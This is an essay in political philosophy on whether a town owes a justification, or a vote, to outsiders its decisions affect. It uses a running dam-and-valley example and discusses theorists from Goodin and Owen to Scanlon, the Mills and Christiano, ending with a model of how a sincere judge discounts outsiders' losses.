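# Self-serving justification when those affected have no voice

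## What does it mean to owe outsiders a justification but not a vote?

Democratic theorists have long disagreed about what a group owes to outsiders who have to live with its decisions. Suppose a town is short of water. It can dam a river, which will flood a valley in the next county where 200 people live and farm, or it can pump groundwater, which will dry up the wells of 200 villagers to the south. The town puts the question to its voters, who choose the dam. The valley farmers pay the town no taxes, obey none of its by-laws and have no vote in it.

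The farmers are *outsiders*, meaning people who are affected by a decision but have no vote or other formal share in making it. The town is the *decision-maker*. On one view the town owed the farmers a vote, while on a more modest view it owed them a justification. The modest view leaves the choice to the town but requires it to be able to defend the dam to the farmers as well as to its own residents. A requirement of this kind is a *standard of justification*. Under it, the town doesn't have to let the farmers vote, but it can't decide as if nobody lived in the valley. The problem is that the town also seems to be the one judging whether its justification is good enough.

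### The all-affected principle as a membership rule

The case for giving the farmers a vote usually starts from the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects has some claim on how it is made. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law in the Justinian Code that all must approve what touches all. The modern version owes most to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in it. Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that Dahl thought this very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but almost at once listed its awkward consequences. One came from a Latin American friend, who said half-seriously that his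 people should vote in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them.

Most theorists use the all-affected principle as a *membership rule*, a rule for who may take part in deciding. Democracy needs such a rule but cannot establish one democratically. If the town votes on whether the farmers may vote, someone must first settle who votes on that, and so on without end. In *Democratic inclusion*, Bauböck (2018) quotes the lawyer Ivor Jennings: "the people cannot decide unless somebody decides who are the people". The all-affected principle appears to offer a way out because it depends on whose interests are at stake, which no prior vote has to settle.

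A rival rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to everyone whom a government's laws bind. It has historical precedent. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women who could mount the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. But the principle does little for the farmers, because the town floods them without governing them.

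### Decision-dependence

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the usual form of the membership rule, which gives a vote to everyone the decision *actually* affects, is incoherent. The problem is *decision-dependence*: who is affected, in Goodin's words as Bauböck quotes them, "depends upon what the decision actually turns out to be", and that depends on who votes.

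Some invented numbers for the dam vote make the circle visible. Suppose that 6,050 townspeople favour the dam and 5,950 favour pumping.

1. With only the town voting, the dam wins by 100. The dam affects the farmers, so the farmers should have had a vote.
2. Add the 200 farmers, who all vote for pumping. Pumping now wins, 6,150 to 6,050. But pumping leaves the valley alone and dries up the villagers' wells. So the farmers should not have voted after all, and the villagers should have.
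3. Strike off the farmers and add the 200 villagers, who all vote for the dam. The dam wins, 6,250 to 5,950, and the farmers are again the ones with a claim to vote.

If everyone affected by a decision gets a vote on it, an official can't draw up the electoral roll before polling day. Who belongs on the roll depends on the result, because each possible result affects different people.

The natural fix is to include everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect. Lagerspetz uses a similar two-option example and finds this the intuitive reading, because both groups have something at stake whichever option wins. The official can then complete the roll by including both farmers and villagers.

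Goodin thought the repair had to go further, because the power to set the agenda also affects people's interests. Somebody chose to put a dam and pumping on the ballot, and other options would have affected other people. The rule must therefore cover everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect, which is almost everyone. As Lagerspetz observes, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to any other, so the town's water budget could in principle have paid for a clinic on another continent. Goodin accepted this result and wrote that, at least in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything ...". He conceded that this was impractical and proposed to look for the nearest workable approximation.

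Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that it ruins the principle for its original purpose, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. On this reading, no boundary is justified in the ideal case. The ideal does not help with second-best choices either. If the whole world cannot vote on the dam, it does not follow that the county or the river basin should, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against those larger electorates.

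Goodin also held that including too many voters does no harm. He argued that if a decision affects a thousand people and a million others have no stake in it, the million will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the thousand will decide. This seems far too optimistic. Lagerspetz replies that people with little at stake often vote from prejudice, from a mistaken idea of their interests, or because they dislike how their neighbours live. Their votes would then not cancel out, and the million could outvote the thousand.

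Other theorists have tried to keep "possibly affected" from expanding to "everyone". Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This breaks the circle, because the state's authority and capacity are in place before anyone votes. Warren counts only effects on a person's self-determination and self-development, and lets the claim grow stronger with the size of the effect. Someone who lost a farm would surely qualify, unlike someone who paid slightly more for the valley's cheese. The argument therefore need not end in Goodin's global electorate, though Goodin himself has continued to favor an expansive view. Fung and Gray describe a 2024 chapter in which he argues that political authority and the franchise should follow the density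 of human interaction rather than territory.

### Owen's duty of justification

In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), the political philosopher David Owen defends the "actually affected" wording against Goodin's charge of incoherence, but denies that being affected gives anyone a right to be included.

As Bauböck reports it, Owen defends the wording by looking at the effect of choosing between the options on an agenda that is already set. Goodin's circle arises if one looks instead at the impact of whichever option wins. The town's agenda is "dam or pumping", and the farmers and the villagers are both actually affected by that choice, whichever way it goes. Anyone can know this before the vote. People whom only a different agenda would have affected are not counted. This defence requires Owen to take the agenda as given, which Bauböck accepts because he regards agenda-setting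 as the core power of a self-governing people, and so as reserved for members.

Owen next considers two arguments that affected people are entitled to inclusion. The argument from interlinked interests, which goes back to Goodin, is roughly that neighbours should share an electorate because what each does affects the others. If a river ties the valley to the town in the same way, the same reason applies across the county line. The argument from tracking power is that influence should follow power, so if the town can flood a farm, the farmer should have some influence over the town. Owen concludes that neither argument can support the principle as a criterion of democratic inclusion. Both support a claim about the scope of a duty of justification, which concerns whom the town must justify itself to and doesn't determine who belongs to the town.

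The dam case suggests why the arguments might not establish a right to vote. If the farmers' livelihoods depend on the town's choice, the town has a reason to give weight to those livelihoods, and if it has power over the farmers, there is a reason to restrain that power. A vote is one way to do these things, but a hearing, a treaty between the counties or a court order might also work. Neither reason justifies a vote in particular without the further premise that nothing less would be enough. Lagerspetz reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. He holds that being affected ordinarily creates a right to be heard, which may include rights to information, consultation, complaint or appeal, but that a right to equal participation requires additional premises.

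Owen's duty is more demanding than a press release. On Bauböck's account of it, a decision-maker has to take affected interests into account while it is still deciding, so a town that builds first and explains afterwards has already failed. The people affected have a claim to a voice in the deliberation, and to a justification that respects them as "autonomous sources of valid claims". This also separates the duty from a well-known test proposed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. As Lagerspetz points out, a decision-maker can meet that test on paper, by showing that people could agree, without anybody asking them. (The political theorist Arash Abizadeh draws a related line between hypothetical justification and justification in a process open to those affected.)

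In a later exchange with Bauböck, Owen distinguishes three roles in a decision. "Discursive" members may speak or have their interests represented, "editorial" members may contest what the government does, and "authorial" members authorise it. Being affected entitles a person to the discursive role, so the farmers may address the town meeting, but that role does not let them challenge the outcome or dismiss the people who chose it.

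One reason for outsiders to accept a justification without a vote is that a vote may be worth even less to them. If both the farmers and the villagers could vote, the dam would win by 6,250 to 6,150, and the farmers would lose the valley anyway. Bauböck sees the same difficulty in proposals for cross-border referendums on nuclear power plants near a frontier, because the larger country decides if all the votes are counted together. He would require a separate majority on each side, which amounts to a veto, and he admits that governments will find little support for giving one to their neighbours. A standard of justification, if it protects the farmers at all, does so by requiring the town to show that its reasons hold up against what the farmers lose, however the votes fall.

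Owen keeps the all-affected principle as a membership rule, but only for the first of two stages. At that stage, it determines who belongs to the "pre-political" group that decides whether to found a polity at all. Once the polity exists, a version of the all-subjected principle determines who belongs to its electorate. Suppose the town and its neighbours were considering a new river authority with power to issue binding orders. On Owen's scheme, everyone who would be affected by founding the authority should share in that decision, and afterwards those subject to its orders should elect it. The farmers' claim is therefore much stronger before a polity exists than after.

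The second stage is open to dispute. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue that even the best account of being subject to the law has serious difficulties, and that theorists might best resolve them by treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one. If they are right, Owen cannot separate the two principles into stages as neatly as he wants, and the farmers again have a claim to a vote.

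### The objection

Suppose, though, that Owen is right and the town owes the farmers a justification and no vote. The objection then runs as follows.

1. A standard of justification needs someone to apply it, that is, to judge whether the reasons offered to outsiders were good enough.
2. Outsiders have no vote or other formal share in the decision.
3. So the decision-maker applies the standard to its own decision.
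4. The decision-maker has an interest in the result.
5. So the standard may protect outsiders no better than a rule that leaves them out.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual. The first follows from what a standard is, and the second from the definition of an outsider. Step 3 does not follow from them, because a court or a panel from a third county could apply the standard instead. It requires the further assumption that no such body exists or that outsiders cannot get a hearing before it, which is an empirical matter that varies between institutions. The assumption is often fair for decisions that cross national borders. Bauböck describes the international system as designed to reduce the duty of states to justify themselves to people outside their borders. At most, it supports duties towards other states, mostly after the decision. He concludes that each polity is itself morally obliged to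 take up the task of justification whenever its decisions are likely to have a significant impact outside. This seems right as a statement of duty, but it also leaves the decision-maker to apply the standard itself, as in step 3.

Premise 4 is empirical too, though in the dam case it hardly needs evidence, because the town wants the water. The step from there to the conclusion assumes, without stating it, that an interest in the result biases judgment. This is a claim about psychology and institutions, and it could be false. A town council that knows how its position looks might take extra care to be fair to the valley. The "no better" in the conclusion is a comparison that also needs evidence. Even a council that always finds its own decisions justified may choose differently because it had to listen to the farmers first. Fung and Gray count requiring decision-makers to review the effects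 on those affected as a real form of influence, though a weaker one than voting.

Voting has an advantage here that does not depend on psychology. If the farmers had votes, the town would have to count them even if nobody there found the farmers' reasons persuasive, whereas a farmer's argument affects the decision only if it persuades somebody on the council. A right to contest the decision would narrow the difference. Bauböck argues that the people a government rules must keep watch over it, through rights to challenge what it does. But he derives those rights from being subject to the government's coercion, so the farmers do not have them if the town does not govern the valley. He does allow outsiders other safeguards, including seats on consultative bodies and even votes on particular laws, which raises the question of whether people with such powers are still outsiders.

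Owen escaped decision-dependence by taking the agenda as given, but the town sets the agenda, which makes matters worse for him. Suppose a third option, a pipeline from a distant lake, would have spared both the valley and the wells but raised the town's water bills. If the council never lists it, the town owes the farmers only a comparison between flooding them and ruining the villagers, which makes the dam fairly easy to defend. The farmers can mention the pipeline when they speak, but the town decides whether it goes on the ballot.

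## Can a justification count if those affected took no part in it?

The worry so far has been that the town may judge its own reasons badly, but suppose it judges them well. The council considers the pipeline as well as the dam and the pumping, finds that the lake really is too far away, gives the loss of the valley the weight it deserves, and correctly concludes that the dam is the least bad choice. A fair-minded farmer who went through the reasons would have to agree, but nobody has spoken to a farmer. If the farmers still have grounds for complaint, part of the objection is a matter of principle, and better judgment will not remove it. If they don't, the objection depends entirely on how well decision-makers judge.

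### Hypothetical and actual justification

The distinction needed here comes from Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), which starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy. On this account, a person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, which means not being subject to another's will. Coercion sometimes damages the first two, but Abizadeh thinks it always invades independence, even for a slave whose master leaves her plenty of good options. A state must therefore either stop coercing people or justify the coercion to them in a way that respects their autonomy.

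Abizadeh argues that liberals and democrats understand this demand differently. For liberals, the state must be able in principle to justify its power to everyone, taking account of each person's interests and status as free and equal. This restricts what can count as a good reason but leaves open who takes part in giving it. A state can therefore complete this *hypothetical justification* without consulting them, as with Habermas's test. Democrats demand *actual justification*, through a process in which those affected can take part on terms consistent with their freedom and equality. An enlightened autocrat could meet the liberal demand with laws that every subject has good reason to accept, but those laws would lack democratic legitimacy because they are his edicts.

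The perfect council is an enlightened autocrat to the valley. Whether the farmers there have lost anything depends on why autonomy requires participation, and Abizadeh leaves two answers open. Democratic institutions may be necessary to protect people from coercive encroachment, or people may need to be able to see themselves as authors of the laws that bind them. If participation is only a protection, a council that never makes mistakes seems to make it redundant. Only the second answer therefore supports an objection of principle, because if authorship matters in itself, the farmers lack something however good the decision is.

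Abizadeh does not say whether actual justification requires people to take part directly or allows representatives to do so for them. He thinks a bare majority vote is not enough when an entrenched majority can impose laws on a minority without giving reasons, so a vote in which the farmers were simply outnumbered wouldn't satisfy him. He does allow a state to control its borders by itself if a process open to foreigners has first delegated that control to it. By analogy, the town could decide about its river alone if the valley had taken part in agreeing on the rules under which each county manages its water.

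Abizadeh's argument, however, rests on coercion rather than on being affected. He concludes that states owe foreigners a democratic justification for border controls because these controls use guards, fences and prisons against foreigners as well as citizens. He doesn't reject the all-affected principle but says he doesn't need it. In the dam case, if deputies clear the valley before the water rises, the town uses force on the farmers, and his argument probably covers them. Pumping might ruin the villagers just as thoroughly by drying up their wells, but nobody would use or threaten force against them. Anyone who wants actual participation for the villagers too therefore needs a separate argument that starts from being affected. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen look for one in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless* (2021) and conclude that the principle has no such basis.

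### Scanlon's test

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known alternative, which doesn't require anyone to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* presents his view as holding that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. To test a principle that would permit the act, we compare the person it burdens most with the person who would fare worst under each alternative principle. If every alternative would burden someone more heavily, the first person's objection is not reasonable. The comparison is between individuals, so small complaints from many people do not add up to outweigh a large complaint from one.

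If the pipeline is feasible, a farmer would lose her home under a principle that let towns flood inhabited land to save money, while the alternative would raise each townsperson's water bill. None of the town's 12,000 voters has a complaint nearly as serious as hers, so she can reasonably reject the principle, and the dam is wrong. If the pipeline isn't feasible, one has to compare losing a farm with losing a well, and the answer is much less obvious.

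In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism" because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about people's reasons to accept or reject principles. He calls this form of justification "interactive", but the interaction is between reasons. The farmer's reasons to object count against the reasons of people in other positions, even if these people never meet. Habermas and the philosopher Nicholas Southwood ground morality in deliberation between people. Scanlon replies that this is no more fundamental, because their accounts also ultimately rest on claims about reasons.

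If Scanlon is right, talking to the farmers may provide excellent evidence about whether the dam is justified, but it is not part of what makes the dam justified. The perfect council already has all the evidence, so it does not need to talk to them.

Scanlon's disagreement with the philosopher Gerald Gaus suggests why people's own standards should not settle the matter either. Gaus holds that a principle is justifiable only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no principle at all. Scanlon points out that a single person who thinks certain others don't deserve help could then defeat any requirement to help them. A real meeting that needed everyone's consent would have the same defect, since a townsman who thought valley people didn't matter could block a pipeline as easily as a farmer could block a dam. This doesn't refute Abizadeh, who asks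 for participation and not unanimity, but it does mean that participation alone can't make a justification good.

### Forst and Benhabib on speaking for oneself

The German philosopher Rainer Forst judges reasons by criteria close to Scanlon's, but he also wants those affected to take part. In *The Right to Justification* he argues that every person has a basic right to reasons that are reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim for themselves what they deny to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. Generality means that everyone affected must be able to share the reasons, with nobody's objections left out. Scanlon cites this requirement alongside his own interactive idea. The town would fail the requirement if it flooded its neighbour for water while denying an upstream county the right to do the same, or if it assumed that a farmer would value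 a cash payment as a shopkeeper would.

A perfect council could meet both criteria. But Forst also demands that people be able to use the right themselves, by asking for reasons, contesting them and helping to shape the institutions where this happens. He insists on this most strongly where some people hold political power over others. He thinks that people who merely receive good treatment, however good, are not yet respected as people who can give and demand reasons.

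This view has some merit. A woman whose brother manages all her money without ever asking her has a complaint even if he manages it faultlessly. But the money is hers, whereas the farmers share the river and the water shortage with others. The example supports a right to control what belongs to you, which in the valley might mean a right to refuse to sell. It less clearly supports a right to share in a decision about what two counties and a village all need. Forst has to add that living under someone else's power is enough like having someone else run your affairs for the same complaint to apply, and Scanlon's followers can resist this point.

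Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher who also works in Habermas's tradition, doubts that anyone could judge perfectly without listening. Her main target in *Situating the Self* (1992) was John Rawls, who proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. Benhabib argued that people who know nothing that distinguishes them are not really different people, so the only point of view left is that of the person imagining them. Anyone who reasons for another person in this way substitutes their own view for the other's. They can learn what a particular farmer needs, and how she understands her situation, only when she speaks.

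Scanlon has a partial answer, because his theory involves no veil and the parties know their own circumstances. But he relies on "generic reasons", meaning what people in a given position commonly have reason to want, rather than particular individuals' aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about. Jeb wants no part of modern life, gains nothing from air travel and faces a small risk of being hit by falling debris. Dismissing his objection as eccentric seems disrespectful, because he has thought about it and it looks reasonable. A better reply is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own ways of life, even if some of these impose small risks on others. That may be true, but the theorist chose the level of generality at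 which Jeb comes out ahead, and Jeb might have chosen a different one.

In its strongest form, Benhabib's complaint is that the perfect council cannot exist, because a council that has never met the farmers doesn't know what it is weighing. This is a powerful point, but it concerns knowledge, while Forst's concerns status. Once the council has held hearings and listened carefully, it has largely answered Benhabib, but the farmers still have no share in the decision. Even Benhabib may not be completely answered, because people change their minds when they talk to each other, and no one can find out beforehand what the farmers would think after talking with the villagers.

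### Does coercion require participation?

Abizadeh's critics have focused on his inference from the use of force to a right to participate. The British political theorist David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that coercion, which makes someone do a particular thing, differs from prevention, which closes off one course and leaves others open. Because prevention need not undermine autonomy, he argued, border controls can restrict foreigners' freedom without entitling them to a say. Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) discusses several of Miller's examples. In one, Jane tells Peter that she will go with him to any restaurant except a certain Thai one, which rules out one option but leaves his autonomy intact. In another, a Scottish landowner threatens that anyone who lands on his remote island will be shot, and most of the people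 he threatens have no wish to go there.

Miller's view is appealing because other people's decisions close off our options all the time, and hardly anyone thinks each of those decisions gives us a right to take part. If autonomy means having a decent range of lives to choose from, it depends on the options that remain. Miller accepts that prevention needs democratic justification when it leaves people too few options. On this view, a farmer who can buy similar land in the next valley has a weaker claim to a say than one who will never farm again, even though the town has treated both the same way.

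Abizadeh answers by changing the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. She has plainly coerced him, even though every other restaurant in town is still open to him. Laws against murder also only prevent people from doing something, so Miller would have to exempt much of the criminal law from democratic justification. Abizadeh quotes a 1989 book in which Miller criticised the economist Friedrich Hayek for this same mistake, because someone who obeys a threat avoids the punishment but is still coerced. Abizadeh seems right on this point.

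James rejects Abizadeh's conclusion in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, but even he finds that reply convincing. He asks instead who is "subject to" the coercion. He argues that a servant of one master is not subject to a second merely because the second would drive her off if she came to his door. James lives near a maximum-security prison and cycles past it without feeling that it threatens his autonomy, though he would come under its control if he went in to teach. He also thinks that only people subject to coercion involuntarily and indefinitely have a claim to democratic participation. For others, a hypothetical justification or their express consent may be enough.

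James's criterion gives a strange result for the farmers. They lose their land against their will, but the town removes them once and doesn't rule them afterwards, so a hypothetical justification would probably be enough. Yet under the same criterion, a resident of the town has a right to take part in deciding where people may park. The criterion was made for continuing relations between a state and the people in it, and it seems a poor guide to a single act that nobody can undo.

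### Exclusion or inequality?

In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, the political theorist Zoltan Miklosi (2012) argues that people who use the principle to defend global democracy never say what is wrong with being affected by a decision one had no part in. Some such situations do seem wrong, but he thinks inequality, rather than exclusion, can fully explain why.

A variation on the dam case shows how this might work. Suppose the river has two branches, with the town upstream on one and the valley upstream on the other, so that each can flood the other's land. Neither has a vote in the other's elections, and each could suffer badly from what the other decides. But they can bargain as equals, and it's hard to see what either has to complain about. If the town were upstream on both branches, the valley would have its complaint again, though it would be no more excluded from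 the town's elections than before.

Miklosi's diagnosis would not justify the enlightened autocrat, because even a council that judges perfectly has power over the valley that the valley lacks over it. But the diagnosis does change the remedy, since a treaty or joint control of the sluice gates might make the two sides equal, while 200 votes among more than 12,000 would not.

Separating the two diagnoses requires a case of exclusion without inequality. In one such case, an old statute settles water disputes by drawing lots, and the dam wins the draw. Town and valley are equally excluded from the decision, and nobody has used power over anyone. If authorship matters in itself, everyone has lost something, including the townspeople. Perhaps they have, but the loss seems much smaller than in the autocrat's case. This suggests that much of what people dislike about the autocrat is his position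 above them, as Miklosi's view implies.

### Infants and animals

Some of the farmers have babies, and there are cattle in the valley. The town would wrong a baby if it flooded her home and made no provision for her, and it would be wrong to leave the cattle to drown. Neither babies nor cattle can take part in justification. So participation can't be a condition of every justification, unless a decision that affects a baby can never be justified to her.

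Hypothetical justification can more easily include those who take no part, because it never required anyone to argue. Scanlon suggests two ways of dealing with animals. One is to restrict his theory to what people owe one another and leave duties to animals to another part of morality. The other is to bring in trustees. As Elmore explains this proposal, a trustee judges principles on the animal's behalf, and any principle the trustee can reasonably reject is ruled out. Future people are easier still to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a power plant will leak radiation in a hundred years, we can ask today whether its victims could reasonably object, even though nobody can bargain with them.

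Utilitarians find the appeal to a trustee too roundabout. They say that hurting a cow is wrong because the cow suffers, not because somebody could complain on its behalf. A contractualist can concede that there is more than one kind of wrong, and that our duties to animals differ in kind from our duties to each other because we can't meaningfully justify ourselves to a cow. That reply is much harder to accept when it is applied to human beings who can't follow a justification. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* mentions the charge that the theory has implausible implications for people with limited cognitive abilities. No one can explain the dam to a farmer with advanced dementia either, but it would be very odd to conclude that the town's duties to her resemble its duties to the herd.

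These cases show that a justification can count even if those affected took no part in it, but one can still hold that people who *can* take part must be allowed to. The town need not ask the baby because she cannot speak, but her mother can. Deciding on the mother's behalf, however wisely, treats her as if she were the baby. So Forst and Abizadeh can still demand that competent adults be included, provided that they explain why being able to reason with others should entitle a person to do it. Their explanation will have to appeal to the value of authorship or of being respected as a reasoner, which is where they already disagreed with Scanlon.

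### What survives if hypothetical justification is enough

If Scanlon is right, the farmers have no complaint against a good decision merely because nobody consulted them, and the objection of principle fails. The original objection still stands, because a real council would be applying the test to its own decision. The council may be biased or ignorant of life in the valley, so Benhabib's complaint would then be a reason to expect it to make mistakes.

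Scanlon's theory also gives outsiders a ground for demanding some actual procedure. Scanlon argues that people have strong reason to want not only to avoid being harmed or intruded upon, but also to have justified confidence that they won't be, which he identifies with what John Stuart Mill called security. A principle that lets a town flood its neighbours whenever it has correctly judged the flooding to be justified gives a farmer in the valley no such confidence, because she may be unable to tell a council that has judged correctly from one that hasn't. She could perhaps reasonably reject it in favour of one that also required notice, a hearing or an outside check, as long as these burdened the town less than the insecurity burdens her.

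The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that points the same way. Officials must remove hazardous waste from a city, and can either warn the public or do it in secret. Warning the public will lead to more injuries, because some people will ignore the warnings. Contractualists still defend the open policy, partly because everyone has reason to object to officials hiding information because they think the public can't handle it. Critics reply that the warnings only make things worse for a person who can't resist going to look. If the contractualists are right, though, a test that can be applied without consulting anyone can still require a decision-maker to tell people what it is about to do to them. That would not give them a part in making the decision, since a farmer can receive a warning, or even win an outside check, without deciding anything.

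Another version of the objection holds even if the council makes no mistakes. Scanlon allows that facts about reasons may not settle every moral question, and that some necessary rules, such as those protecting privacy, could take several acceptable forms. If the dam and the pumping are both defensible, correct reasoning alone can't determine which to choose. The council can pick whichever suits the town every year without ever reasoning badly. The farmers could surely object to a principle that always let the stronger party break the tie. Drawing lots or taking turns would meet that complaint without giving the farmers a vote.

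## Why might a sincere decision-maker judge its own answer too kindly?

A real council won't be perfect, but it may well be sincere. Suppose the town's councillors read the engineer's report, spend several evenings arguing about the valley, and vote for the dam believing they have treated the farmers fairly. According to the argument from partial judgment, they will still tend to favour the town, because they know from experience what a water shortage is like but have to imagine losing a farm.

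This argument supplies the unstated premise of the objection to self-judged standards, which is that an interest in the result biases judgment. If honest people are biased in this way too, the town can't solve the problem just by electing honest councillors and needs some other check. Writers worked out much of the argument in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in disputes about whether colonists, Catholics, women and workers needed votes of their own.

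### Virtual representation

In 1765 the British Parliament passed the Stamp Act, a tax on paper documents in the American colonies. The colonists elected nobody to Parliament, but the Act's defenders said they had *virtual representation*, meaning that members of Parliament represented them without being elected by them. The defenders argued that the people of Leeds, Birmingham and Manchester elected no members either, yet Parliament represented them.

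In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies*, the Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany (1765) denied that the colonists were in the same position as English non-voters. He argued that a non-voter in Manchester was reasonably safe because a tax that oppressed him would also fall on voters and members of Parliament. The colonists lacked this protection because a tax that applied only in America might not affect a single English voter, and might even become popular in England if people expected it to lighten their own burdens.

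Dulany's test is roughly whether the people who decide would suffer from a bad decision. A newcomer to the town who can't vote yet is fairly safe by this test, because the council can't raise her water bill without raising everyone else's. The farmers aren't safe, because flooding them keeps the bills low.

Dulany conceded that England and the colonies had allied interests, and that an injury to America would eventually hurt England too. But the harm would be remote, and few people had the opportunity or ability to follow the reasoning needed to foresee it, so an English voter who missed it was at worst inattentive.

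The politician Edmund Burke wrote the best-known definition of virtual representation 27 years later, while arguing for letting Irish Catholics vote. He wrote that it exists where representatives share the interests, feelings and desires of people who did not choose them. He thought it was in many cases better than actual representation, because voters may choose badly while common interests rarely mislead. But he thought it couldn't last unless it rested on some actual representation. Irish Catholics had none, and Burke saw no sympathy between them and the Protestants who governed them. He said that thousands of people in Ireland had never spoken to a Catholic except a servant, a workman or a stranger who gave them directions.

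The council doesn't meet Burke's conditions for virtual representation of the valley. Its interest in the dam conflicts with the farmers', no farmer votes in its elections, and a councillor may know the valley only from driving through it.

### The two Mills and the *Appeal*

James Mill argued in *Government*, an essay for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, that a man with power over others will use it to make them serve his will, so a community needs to control its rulers through elections. But he thought the electorate could leave out anyone whose interests were "indisputably included in those of other individuals". He put children in this group, because their parents' interests covered theirs, and nearly all women, because their fathers' or husbands' did.

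William Thompson's *Appeal of one half of the human race* (1825) replies to that one paragraph. Anna Wheeler collaborated on it, and according to Duke University Libraries' *Anna Wheeler*, Thompson considered the text their joint property. They began by counting the people Mill had left out. Children and young people made up about half of the human race in most countries, and women made up half of the adults, so adult men were about a quarter. On Mill's account, these men would plunder and enslave one another whenever nothing stopped them, yet the other three quarters could safely rely on their goodwill. Mill rejected the old claim that the interests of single rulers and small elites merged with those of their subjects, but he made the same claim about husbands.

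This shows that Mill contradicted himself, but it has little bearing on a sincere council, because his law of power describes people who want to exploit others. The part of the *Appeal* that applies to the town is Thompson and Wheeler's denial that this law is basic to human nature. In their view, people have no inborn wish either to help or to harm others. They want to be happy, and they trample on other people's happiness only when they judge, correctly or not, that it conflicts with their own. They misuse power in this way only when they lack both the knowledge of how their interests are connected with other people's and the habit of sympathy that would lead them to act on it.

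A council can lack knowledge of the valley and sympathy for its people without any malice. If the town has always been able to take what it wanted from the river, nobody there has ever needed to find out how the valley uses it. Thompson and Wheeler thought that the strong sympathize less with the weak the less they resemble each other, and that unchecked power almost always destroys whatever knowledge and sympathy its holders began with. If that's true, electing kind and well-informed councillors will help only for a while.

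The philosopher John Stuart Mill disagreed with his father, James Mill, about people excluded from power. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that those in power are always liable to overlook the interests of the excluded, and that when they do consider those interests, they see them very differently from the people concerned. His example was the British working class. He thought members of Parliament sincerely wanted to do their duty to the poor, but he doubted whether even one leading member thought the workers had a case on strikes. In his view, the workers' opinions deserved a respectful hearing and were sometimes as close to the truth as their employers', though he didn't claim they were usually closer.

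A hearing does more to correct the mistake of overlooking an interest than the mistake of seeing it differently from the people affected. If the council has never heard of a graveyard in the valley, a farmer can tell them about it. But if the councillors know about the graveyard and think moving it is a minor inconvenience, she has to change how they see it, and she may fail even if they listen politely for an hour.

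### Christiano's argument for an equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano developed the modern version of the argument, most fully in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

1. People live differently, so their interests differ.
2. Each person understands her own interests better than other people's, and her view of what justice requires tends to lean towards her own interests and experience.
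3. She can't fully correct for this by trying harder, because she would use the same judgment to make the correction.
4. So if some people decide for everyone, their decisions will tend to favour them, even if they sincerely aim at justice.
5. An equal say lets each person push back against the leanings of the others.

Christiano adds that people have an interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. Someone without a say has good reason to believe that the decisions are biased against her, and anyone who tries to show her otherwise must ask her to rely on the judgment she has reason to doubt.

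Christiano argues against letting either side decide alone, and the argument does not assume that the people excluded from the decision are better judges. The farmers know what the valley is worth to them, but they have to imagine the water shortage, and if they alone could decide, they would probably lean towards leaving the river as it is.

It is much less clear that the argument supports giving outsiders a vote. Christiano thinks that people are entitled to an equal say when they share a common world, in which nearly all their basic interests are connected and each has about as much at stake as the others. The town's residents arguably share such a world, since the council decides about their schools, roads and taxes as well as their water. The farmers have an enormous stake in one decision and almost none in the rest. Cabrera (2014), in *Individual rights and the democratic boundary problem*,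 lists Christiano among the theorists who defend existing boundaries because of relations that exist only within a domestic democracy.

The bias that Christiano describes is probably worse between the town and the valley than within the town, because the councillors know less about the farmers than about one another. But the equal say meant to correct it applies only within the town. A person can therefore accept everything Christiano says about judgment, conclude that the farmers have no vote, and still need to find another way to correct the bias.

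### A discount on other people's losses

A simple model helps show how much difference a sincere bias would make. Suppose, for illustration, that a project brings gains of G = 100 to the town's members and losses of C to outsiders, measured in the same units. A fair judge approves the project if C is less than G. A judge that discounts outsiders' losses by a fraction b sees a loss of C as (1 − b)C, so it approves the project if (1 − b)C is less than G, that is, if C is less than G/(1 − b).

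| Discount b | Judge approves outsider costs up to about | Largest net loss it would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With b = 0.3, the council approves a dam that causes the farmers a loss of 130, because it sees the loss as only 91. It can honestly report that the dam does more good than harm. The council would not discover the mistake from its own reasoning, since on its figures the benefits exceed the losses by 9.

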